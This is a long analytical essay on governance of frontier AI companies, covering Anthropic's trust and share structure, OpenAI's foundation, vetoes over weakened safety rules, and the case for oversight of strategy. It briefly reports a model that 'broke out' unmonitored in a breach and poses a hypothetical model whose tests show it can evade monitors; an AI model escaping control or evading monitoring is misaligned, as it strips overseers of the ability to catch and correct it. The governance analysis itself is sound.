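| Anthropic, July 2026: the threshold for automated research is reworded | Depends on how one read the earlier text |
| OpenAI, August 2026: more training requires monitoring | No |

The test has to apply to each provision separately. Otherwise a company could combine a weaker rule with several new reporting duties and call the package stronger, as Anthropic might have done in February.

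Some changes that fail the test are still worth making. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its unredacted reports because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Under a veto, the company could still make such a change, but it would first have to persuade someone outside management.

The company should not decide what counts as weakening its safety rules. Anthropic described the May 2025 change as "a minor revision", and any company tends to see its own amendments as clarifications. If the overseers decide, they may stretch the definition until every change needs their approval. An outside reviewer could settle disputes, but would need access to confidential details and some independence from both sides. The most practical arrangement is probably for the company to send every proposed change, with the differences marked, to the overseers, who would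 have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to declare it a weakening and give reasons. Doubtful cases would need their consent. This would have caught the July rewording without delaying OpenAI's new monitoring.

The hardest case for this design is a rule that requires the company to stop until it writes another rule. OpenAI's halt on developing Critical models, for example, ends when the company finishes specifying the safeguards. Although the new standard adds a requirement, it lets work resume. The overseers should have to approve any standard that ends a halt, because otherwise the company could end the halt itself by setting a standard that is easy to meet.

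A veto over weakening the rules also doesn't help when unchanged rules have become too weak. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The model that broke out had no monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. To address such gaps, the overseers would need the right to propose new rules, and the company would have to accept them or explain its refusal by a set deadline.

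## Shaping strategy by choosing directors: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

A body that elects a company's directors influences the company without having to enforce a rule or decide a case. Its choice of directors has some effect on everything they decide, from budgets to the pace of growth, including matters nobody foresaw when the company wrote its safety rules.

The power to choose directors shapes strategy mostly through who is selected. Trustees who want Anthropic to spend more on security can elect a director who has argued for that, and the director may then press the point at every budget meeting for years. The power also works through anticipation. A chief executive who knows that most directors would reject a plan may never propose it, and directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen to the people who can remove them. Outsiders can rarely observe either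 effect, so it is hard to say how strong they are.

The trustees' influence weakens at lower levels of the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees do not approve individual changes to what Claude will refuse to do. The directors also learn about the company mainly from its managers and may come to disagree with the trustees who elected them.

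### The trust's design in 2023

When it closed a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the trust's Class T stock, which has no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder business. Anthropic wanted five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Anthropic gave the trust its board seats in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money, and promised it a majority within four years. In early 2024 the trust elected one of five directors. According to a press account that a reader quoted in the discussion of the critical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust would gain a second seat that July and a third in November. The board later grew to seven members, and the trust's share grew to four seats.

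Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for terms of one year. A trustee who wants another term therefore needs the support of the others, which may discourage dissent. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

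The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the arrangements as of October 7, before the share listing. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement to which the trust was apparently a party. Loops did not claim that the voting agreement obliges the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, but outsiders could not rule it out.

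### The trustees and their knowledge of AI safety

In late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty fifth seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives their backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

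Turnover among the trustees has been quick. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Shah praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs. By October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee.

None of the four is a specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the expertise it wants in trustees. The original five trustees included such specialists, among them Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, reviewed the membership in mid-2026, before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but that they covered the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the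 trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Trustees can judge whether a candidate is honest, independent and willing to challenge a chief executive without knowing how to test a model. They will find it harder to tell whether the directors they have elected are handling a technical danger well. When Anthropic appointed Fontaine, it presented his foreign policy and national security experience as broadening the trust's expertise. If the trust never replaces safety specialists who leave, its range of expertise will be narrower than the company planned.

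The trust's choices for the board have not filled the gap in technical knowledge of AI. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October that Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, made up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's long experience of an industry that must prove its products safe is useful. But the board's technical knowledge of AI seems to lie mainly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive the other directors are supposed to supervise.

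### A majority that lasted 38 days

The trust was slow to use its right to elect a majority of the board. Under the 2024 timetable, it would have had that right by November 2024. About 17 months later, on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that with Narasimhan's appointment, directors chosen by the trust made up a majority. This was still within the four years the company had promised.

The majority ended on May 22, 38 days after the announcement, when Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the trust had elected, left the board. Loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust had still not replaced him by October 7.

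Even the count of three was hard to establish. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment in February did not mention the trust. Because shareholders had filled all the seats reserved for them, Loops inferred that the trust had chosen him. Kingston at first drew the same conclusion, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as one of the trust's choices. Readers can't hold a trust responsible for its choices without knowing which directors it elected.

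The gaps coincided with two important decisions. The rewritten safety policy, which made Anthropic's promise to halt conditional, took effect on February 24, seven weeks before the company announced the trust's majority. Anthropic then prepared its share listing, including permanent voting control for its founders, while Kreps's old seat was empty. The directors may have supported both decisions unanimously, and a full set of trust-elected directors might have changed nothing. Still, the trustees went into these debates without the board majority they could have had.

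A long search can have innocent explanations. A suitable director has to understand an unusual company, accept public scrutiny and have no stake in a competitor or large customer, which excludes much of the technology industry. The trustees also knew that the listing would give the board new legal duties. Still, the trust's main power is to fill four seats, so it should have candidates ready, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to look for them early.

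### The founders' share and the employees' votes

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give Dario Amodei and his six co-founders collective control of most shareholder votes, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then the founders had no extra voting power. The new arrangement came with the company's stock market listing on November 19.

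The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share owned by their company, Founder LLC. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the share has no economic rights. New share issues cannot dilute its vote, and the buyers of ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own.

The founders' voting power therefore depends little on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven had about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, about 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders' holdings come to roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their Class F votes.

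While all seven founders remain in Founder LLC, four of them must agree on how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders favor a candidate by 60% to 40%, the candidate wins 60% of the total, as if the founders' share did not exist. A deadlock among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which public shareholders could choose a director.

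Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, a small number of people can hold the whole 50.1%. If three founders remained, two could form a majority and cast every Class F vote.

Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. On a board of seven, shareholders could then replace only two or three directors a year, which would slow a takeover. The trust's Class T share has no expiration date, so the trust would keep its majority and no longer face the founders as a voting bloc. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

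Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which also has no economic rights. They can vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Class E stock affects who can overrule the trust, but its holders do not help elect the three directors outside the trust's control.

Founder control is common among technology companies. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders win nearly every shareholder vote but can't elect most of the board.

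The founders' 50.1% of the votes applies to general elections for directors, while the trust fills its four seats in a separate election. Winning every general vote, by any margin, would not give the founders any of the trust's seats. Outside investors did lose a seat through the listing, because preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi to the board and the founders' votes now decide who holds her seat.

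### Counting votes in the boardroom

On a full board, the four directors the trust elects can outvote the other three. They do not have to vote together, but the table shows the result if each group does, and how small a change would alter it.

| Board and voting rule | Directors chosen by the trust | Other directors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full board, simple majority | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
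| Full board, five votes needed | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors fall one vote short |
| One of the trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Full board, one of the trust's directors sides with the others | 3 | 4 | The other directors win |

The five-vote rule comes from earlier versions of Anthropic's charter. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, the company needed approval from either 61% of its directors or the one director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, 61% meant at least five votes, so the trust's four directors needed the support of one of the other three. The investors' director could approve these matters by herself. By October 2026 this rule was no longer in the charter, although loops suspected that an unpublished agreement still gave the investors' director some special powers.

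A tie was possible from May onward. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. An empty seat therefore turned the trust's 4–3 advantage into a 3–3 tie that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could settle in most disputes. He arguably could not have settled a tie over the Class F share, because he benefits from it.

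It is not clear whether the tie-break survived the listing. Without one, the ordinary Delaware rule is that a motion needs the support of a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion would fail. If the board split 3–3 on halting a launch that management could carry out on its own authority, the launch would go ahead. If management needed the board's approval, as it does for a risk report that depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument, a 3–3 vote would deny it.

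The trustees can break a tie by electing a fourth director. The charter can give them a majority of the seats, but they have to keep those seats filled to have a majority of the directors.

### Whether the trust can stop a decision

Press accounts disagree about how much the trust can do directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that the trust could block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Frazier found no explicit mandate over releases, even for the board.

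Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly four days after the Bilanz article appeared, mostly resolves the conflict. As Popular AI points out, it expressly denies the trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set strategy, which rules out a general veto.

The report of a blocking power is still partly right. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Loops presumed the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. Selling access to Claude over the internet probably wouldn't count as transferring the model, because the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Giving another company a copy would more naturally count as a transfer. The trust also votes on a few risk reports under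 the company's safety policy.

Suppose the trustees learned that management planned to release a model the trustees thought dangerous. They could not order a delay, but they could ask their four directors to call a board meeting and vote to hold the model back. If the other three directors were opposed, all four would have to agree. If one refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect another. The new director would have a duty to study the evidence before voting and might reach the same conclusion as their predecessor.

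This could take weeks, and the trust once went more than four months without filling an ordinary vacancy. The power to elect directors is therefore a poor substitute for a veto when a release is two weeks away. It suits slower decisions much better, such as how much computing power to buy over the next three years or whether a chief executive should stay. Those decisions leave enough time for the trustees to replace a director and for the new director to change the company's course.

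### Who can override the trust

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. An automated check of the earlier charter by Longterm Wiki put the threshold at 85% of the voting power from November 2025, up from 75%. At 85%, stockholders with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block such a change. The charter also had an alternative route that depended on the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

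Critics thought this might leave the trust with very little power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The site's later analysis of the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, judged that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read.

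Loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter as amended in September 2026. The charter contained no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. In June, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

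The listing moved this power toward insiders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust with the employees' support. The Class E votes matter because the founders apparently can't do this alone. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters, so they have no obvious way to force or prevent an override. Stokel-Walker also stresses that changing the structure is difficult and requires substantial agreement among several parties.

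Under the old rule, the main danger to the trust was that investors would unite against it to protect their money, though large investors with different interests might have found it hard to reach 85%. Those investors did not run the company. Now the people who manage Anthropic can act against the body meant to check them, provided their staff agree. Mission-minded founders may well be less tempted than investors to abolish the trust for profit, but they are more likely to be personally involved in a dispute with it.

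The employees' vote could be a serious obstacle. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they know more than outside shareholders about how the company behaves. But they work for the founders, and most have much of their savings tied to the company's success. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff revolted in his favor. A founder in a similar dispute with the trust might expect the same support.

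Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that someone who does not support its mission ends up holding the Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion.

The trust's power also weakens another check. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats the company as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most board seats. Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. She can't use that seat to choose the trust's four directors, but a member of management now helps oversee the company's governance.

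### The OpenAI Foundation and its shared directors

The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of the commercial company's directors, although it owns only 26% of the equity. No founder or investor can appoint a director, so the foundation's directors have no opposing group to outvote, and the foundation could in principle replace the whole board. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this was stronger protection than earlier restructuring proposals offered, since they would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

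The foundation's weakness is that it shares so many directors with the company. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they elect. At OpenAI, a person who sits on both boards helps approve the company's strategy, then has to judge that strategy as a director of the foundation. If the foundation considered removing the company's board for expanding too fast, several of the people voting would be voting on their own seats and on decisions they had supported.

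Shared directors bring some benefit because they see the company's budgets and plans firsthand, while Anthropic's trustees depend on what the company and their chosen directors tell them. A foundation made up only of outsiders might have great legal power but not know enough about the company to judge when to use it. However, the overlap removes most of the second opinion that a separate body is supposed to provide.

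Zico Kolter and Christiano, the two foundation directors who are not on the company's board, could not outvote the directors who sit on both boards.

OpenAI's arrangement provides more expertise, because Kolter and Christiano can examine technical claims themselves. Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company but currently has no AI researcher among its members. Neither company's legal structure prevents an oversight body from having both expertise and independence.

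The foundation has also been slow to fill seats. Delaware gave it twelve months to find a second outsider, and Christiano joined after more than ten. Until then, Kolter was the only member who could judge the company's board without also sitting on it.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have removed a director of the company it oversees. The directors may have done what the overseers wanted, or the overseers may be reluctant to use their strongest power. The appointments are more informative. Anthropic's trust has mostly picked experienced executives, and OpenAI's foundation has largely kept the company's directors on its own board, so both have favored people with a record of running large organizations over people likely to oppose management on safety.

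OpenAI's sale of shares to the public may also test the foundation's power. In June an expert told Fortune that if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

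## The arguments for and against authority over strategy

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation influence strategy mainly through the directors they choose. An oversight body could also have a direct say, from a right to advise on the company's plans to a right to block them. People who favor this argue that the greatest dangers come from the company's overall course, which no review of a single model covers. Opponents think outsiders can judge a specific model fairly well but would judge business plans badly.

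### Six jobs for an ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out the options a year before OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee. By an ethics board they mean any collective body intended to promote a company's ethical behavior. They list six responsibilities it could have:

- advising the board of directors on strategy
- overseeing the release of models and the publication of research
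- supporting risk assessments, for example by pointing out dangers that staff have missed
- reviewing how the company manages risk in general
- interpreting the company's ethical principles
- receiving reports from whistleblowers

A company could combine several of these. A board that oversees releases, for example, could write the release policy as well as judge each model. The policy might require the company to keep powerful models on its own servers, where it can screen customers, or to release a smaller version first and watch for misuse.

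An ethics board's strategic advice would cover the company's research agenda, plans for making money, partnerships, and dealings with investors and merger partners. The board might argue for more safety research, or warn against advancing a model's abilities faster than the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues include fundraising because new investors who care mostly about profit can gradually pull a company away from its mission.

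They propose that an ethics board only advise on strategy. They acknowledge that the ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything, so its advice will reduce risk only if the directors understand the danger and are willing to act.

They are more favorable to binding decisions in general. They think these would probably make an ethics board more effective and the company's commitment more credible. A separate organization can get the power to make binding decisions by contract, as Meta's Oversight Board did for individual posts. Even then, a company that defies a ruling faces contractual liability at worst. The contract could also let the company's directors override a decision by at least as large a majority as the ethics board's. If seven of ten board members voted to stop a project, five of seven directors would have to vote to continue it.

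Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist creating such a powerful body, and thought the law might limit how much power a company could hand over. They also suggested further research into letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. Anthropic's trust now appoints four of that company's directors.

### Small risks that add up

The simplest argument for wide authority is that small risks accumulate across decisions that are reviewed separately. Suppose a company may release any model whose chance of causing serious harm is no more than 2%, and it plans ten releases, each with an independent 1% chance. All ten pass, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The reviewers would have applied their limit correctly every time and still accepted almost five times as much risk as they would tolerate from a single model.

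The combined risk passes 2% with the third release. To keep the total for all ten releases within 2%, the company would have to limit each one to about 0.2%.

The result depends on the risks being independent. If all ten models relied on the same safeguard, and it either worked for all of them or failed for all of them, the combined risk could be as low as 1%. The combined risk of real releases is probably in between, since a company reuses many of its safeguards but each model brings new abilities. Nobody can measure such risks to the nearest percentage point, but a reviewer who looks at one model at a time has no reason to ask how the risks combine.

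A supporter of narrow authority can answer that the reviewers only need a better rule. The company could set a limit on total risk for the year, and the release committee could keep a running total. With a yearly limit of 2%, the company could release two of the ten models and would choose which two. This would change policy but still give the committee no say in the company's goals or spending. The limit would affect strategy, because a company that can release only two models a year will plan differently, but any serious safety rule has some effect like this.

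The accumulation of risk across releases is therefore a good argument for letting overseers influence policy. It supports giving them authority over strategy only if important risks also build up outside releases, where the committee would not count them.

### Pace, spending and Amodei's proposals

A company's pace and spending determine what choices its reviewers have later. Suppose a company signs a five-year contract for computing power, which it can afford only if sales grow quickly, and puts nearly all its new staff into making models more capable. A year later, the release committee finds a flaw in the monitoring of a new model. The small safety team needs four months to fix it, and each month of delay now costs far more than it would have before the contract. The committee can still block the release, but it is too late to hire the people who would have fixed the flaw in two weeks.

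Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a related argument about the whole industry. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that prevention could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

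Parekh (2026) summarizes the principles in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only at release. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Once models reached certain levels of ability, developers could train or deploy them only with matching gains in safety and security.

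The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, faster each time. Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, though its safety and security teams may use the model.

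Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay helped the company move people into security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the main capability teams to safety and security, and over 100 more were following.

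These decisions concern time and people. A committee that reviewed only finished models could not have made any of them, because the model Anthropic delayed did not yet exist. If Amodei is right that these decisions reduce risk, a release committee has no authority over some of the most useful safety decisions.

But Amodei does not propose that an oversight body inside the company should make them. His principles are for legislators, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A law would slow every developer it covered, while a company's own overseers could slow only that company, which might then lose ground to less careful competitors. One can therefore agree with Amodei about pace and still want a company's overseers to rule only on releases.

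The case for company overseers is that the law he wants does not exist, so for now each company's management sets its own pace. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can extend the 14-day wait, as Amodei says it may, or drop it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

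The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure on Anthropic from investors and competitors. A more sympathetic explanation is that a long wait hurts a company much more when its rivals don't have to wait. Overseers with no shares in the company could weigh these explanations without the same pressure. They might also choose 14 days, but the public would then know that someone other than management thought it was enough.

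### Standards, expertise and speed

A release reviewer can compare test results with a written threshold, so managers know in advance what the reviewer will look for and can contest a decision that doesn't fit the rule. But there is no agreed standard for judging whether a company is growing too fast or should work with an army. Overseers with authority over such questions might enforce their own political or commercial preferences in the name of safety, and the company would find it hard to prove them wrong.

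Overseers can avoid part of this problem by asking narrower questions. They can check whether a company waited 14 days, finished its planned security repairs before training began, or kept a promised share of its computing power for safety research, though nobody can check whether its pace is "responsible". Release thresholds are also less exact than they look. For example, METR was unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the one for AI research. Still, how much safety research is enough will always be a more open question than whether a model can help build a known weapon.

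Strategy also requires knowledge of markets, finance and competitors as well as AI. Few people have all of this knowledge and enough time to oversee strategy. None of the external ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work. One of them, at the police equipment company Axon, held only two official meetings a year.

Ordinary directors have much the same problem, though. Schuett and colleagues point out that many of them work part-time and rely on management for information, which is why they could use an independent adviser. Overseers also need less commercial knowledge than directors. They don't need to know the best price for a Claude subscription to notice that a plan triples the computing budget but leaves the security team unchanged.

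However, directors and overseers, who both work part-time, may rely on each other to assess risks. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it. Directors might likewise treat the overseers' approval as proof that a plan is safe. Requiring the directors to write down their own assessment before they see the overseers' would reduce this danger.

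A more practical objection is that oversight may be too slow. A company may have only a few days to answer a takeover offer or respond to a rival's launch, and it could miss the opportunity if it has to wait for overseers who meet every quarter. Voting rules that require a very large majority, or many members to be present, can make this worse because the oversight body may be unable to decide anything.

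The strategic decisions that matter most for safety are usually slower. Companies plan their largest training runs months ahead, and Anthropic was willing to put one off for six weeks. An ordinary commercial deal could go ahead unless overseers objected within a fixed period. It would be safer to hold a training run that might produce a dangerous model until they had answered. Emergencies would need a small group of board members who could meet the same day.

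### The directors' legal duty

Delaware law makes the board of directors responsible for managing the company. The American Bar Association's corporate law committee takes this to mean that the board's duties include reviewing and approving the company's fundamental financial and operating plans. If an oversight body wrote the strategy and the directors only signed it, the directors would be legally responsible for choices they hadn't made. Shareholders and everyone else would also find it harder to tell who was to blame when a plan failed.

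That is a good reason not to let overseers choose the strategy. It matters little for advice, because the directors still decide. A veto over a few specified decisions is a harder case, since the directors can't make those alone, but they still run the rest of the company. OpenAI's foundation already has such a veto, for example over changes to the company's mission.

Wide authority also makes overseers' misjudgments more damaging. OpenAI's directors misjudged their situation when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned within days. A mistaken decision to hold back one model is usually easier to repair.

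### Judging a plan one helped to write

Suppose that in January a company's overseers help management plan a large training run. They agree to a ten-month timetable and a system for monitoring the model. In November management asks the same overseers to approve the finished model, and tests show that it can evade the monitors. Refusing would mean admitting that their timetable was too short or their monitoring too weak, so they would be tempted to treat the failure as minor.

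This self-review problem can arise even when everyone is honest. People who have spent months improving a plan know all the reasons for it and have answered many of the objections to their own satisfaction. Someone new might take the failed test more seriously. The directors who serve both OpenAI and its foundation already face this problem.

Having the same people approve a company's plan and review the model before launch has advantages. Overseers who approved the plan will notice if management quietly departs from it, and they won't need weeks to learn what the company was trying to do. Reviewers who first see a model just before launch also face pressure.

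The self-review problem is more serious if the overseers drafted the timetable in January, because they are then judging their own work. If they could only accept or reject management's draft, they share less of the responsibility, although they may still be reluctant to admit that they should have rejected it. The problem is thus mainly a reason to keep overseers from drafting plans, or to have different people judge the results, rather than a reason to leave strategy unchecked.

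### What managers tell a strict monitor

Executives may share less information with a powerful overseer. In an ordinary company, the board of directors both advises and monitors the chief executive, and the two jobs can conflict. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this conflict mathematically. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. Since a more independent board interferes more, he may tell it less, and shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board.

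An earlier working paper, Adams and Ferreira (2005), models a company that must choose one project from many. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth looking at, but the board often doesn't. If he tells the board, it can work out which project in the group is best for shareholders. He prefers a somewhat different project and values control for its own sake. The board then tries to take over the decision. If it succeeds, it picks the project; otherwise, it can only advise him.

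The chief executive shares his information when

(V − v) + I × v × (v − b) ≥ 0.

Here V measures his uncertainty about the best project without informed advice, and v measures the smaller uncertainty that remains with it. The first term, V − v, is what he gains from better advice. I is the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and I × v is the increase in the board's chance of taking over if he shares what he knows. When the board does take over, its better information is worth v to him, but he loses b, the value he puts on control. If b is larger than v, the second term is negative and becomes more so as the board's independence grows. If it can outweigh the first term, he shares what he knows only up to a certain level of independence, and tells the board nothing beyond that.

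In an invented example of this trade-off, a manager gains 4 from the overseers' advice and loses 10 if they block her plan. If she says nothing, they have no grounds to block it. Sharing the plan is therefore worth 4 minus 10 times the chance that they block it, so she shares it only when that chance is below 40%. At 30%, sharing gains her 1 on average, and at 50% it loses her 1.

Her decision to share depends on how much sharing *raises* the chance of a block. If the overseers would block a quarter of plans even without her information, she shares until the chance of a block with it reaches 65%. If they refuse every plan that comes without full information, she gains nothing by withholding it. Such a rule could therefore make a strict overseer better informed than a lenient one.

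Adams and Ferreira consider penalties for a chief executive who withholds information, but assume the penalties won't work well because part-time directors may not know what information they need. This problem is worse for strategy than for releases. A release review at OpenAI has standard documents, so the committee can see that a test is missing. But overseers may never learn that management drew up a slower, safer plan and discarded it.

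The theory is a limited guide to AI companies because Adams and Ferreira ask what is best for shareholders, and a board friendly enough to please a chief executive might allow risks that fall mostly on the public. Even shareholders do best with a fully independent board when the chief executive values control very highly and the board can often find out the facts for itself, although he tells such a board nothing.

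That makes independent sources of information especially valuable. Management gains less by withholding information when overseers can also get it from evaluators working inside the company and from employees who can safely approach them. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that, in companies generally, greater board independence is not enough to improve governance without better access to information.

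### Research ethics boards and the Stanford review

Universities have tried both a narrow and a wider form of review. In the United States, research on human subjects needs approval before it begins from an institutional review board, which can reject a study or require changes. The board's job is to protect the people taking part, and under federal rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that much AI research falls outside these boards' remit because it studies an algorithm and has no human subjects.

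As supporters of narrow authority would predict, the boards benefit from their narrow remit because it gives them a defined group of people to protect and a familiar set of questions about consent and risk. But they can miss harms that come later. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus describes a project on wearable robotic devices. The researchers had carefully considered the risks to their test subjects, but not the privacy problems that could arise once people used the devices in everyday life.

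Magnus and colleagues at Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to cover such harms. Its power comes from grant funding. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant program at Stanford must briefly state the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and what they will do about them. After the funder picks the proposals it likes, at least two members of a faculty panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy, read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and may ask the researchers to respond or change their plans.

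Researchers have to take part in the review because the funder doesn't release the money until it is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the funder makes the final decision.

One early proposal was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, a long-range effect that an ordinary ethics board would ignore. The researchers committed to designing the systems for use with a teacher in the room. The panel also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out, so the researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity.

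In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panelists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind the small grants, and those from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those who had not had to revise would do so only if required. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had already made, though one of the four had changed the project's central question. Another interviewee said the panel's advice on data came too late, because the team had already collected it.

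These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers were judging their own behavior, there was no comparison group, and some had applied to the program because it included the review. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. The panel may have supported all 41 proposals because its suggestions fixed the problems. The self-review problem may also have played a part, since the panel had helped improve some of the plans it then judged. Bernstein and colleagues report that panelists tended to act as reviewers when the organizers wanted them to act as coaches, so not everyone was comfortable combining the two roles.

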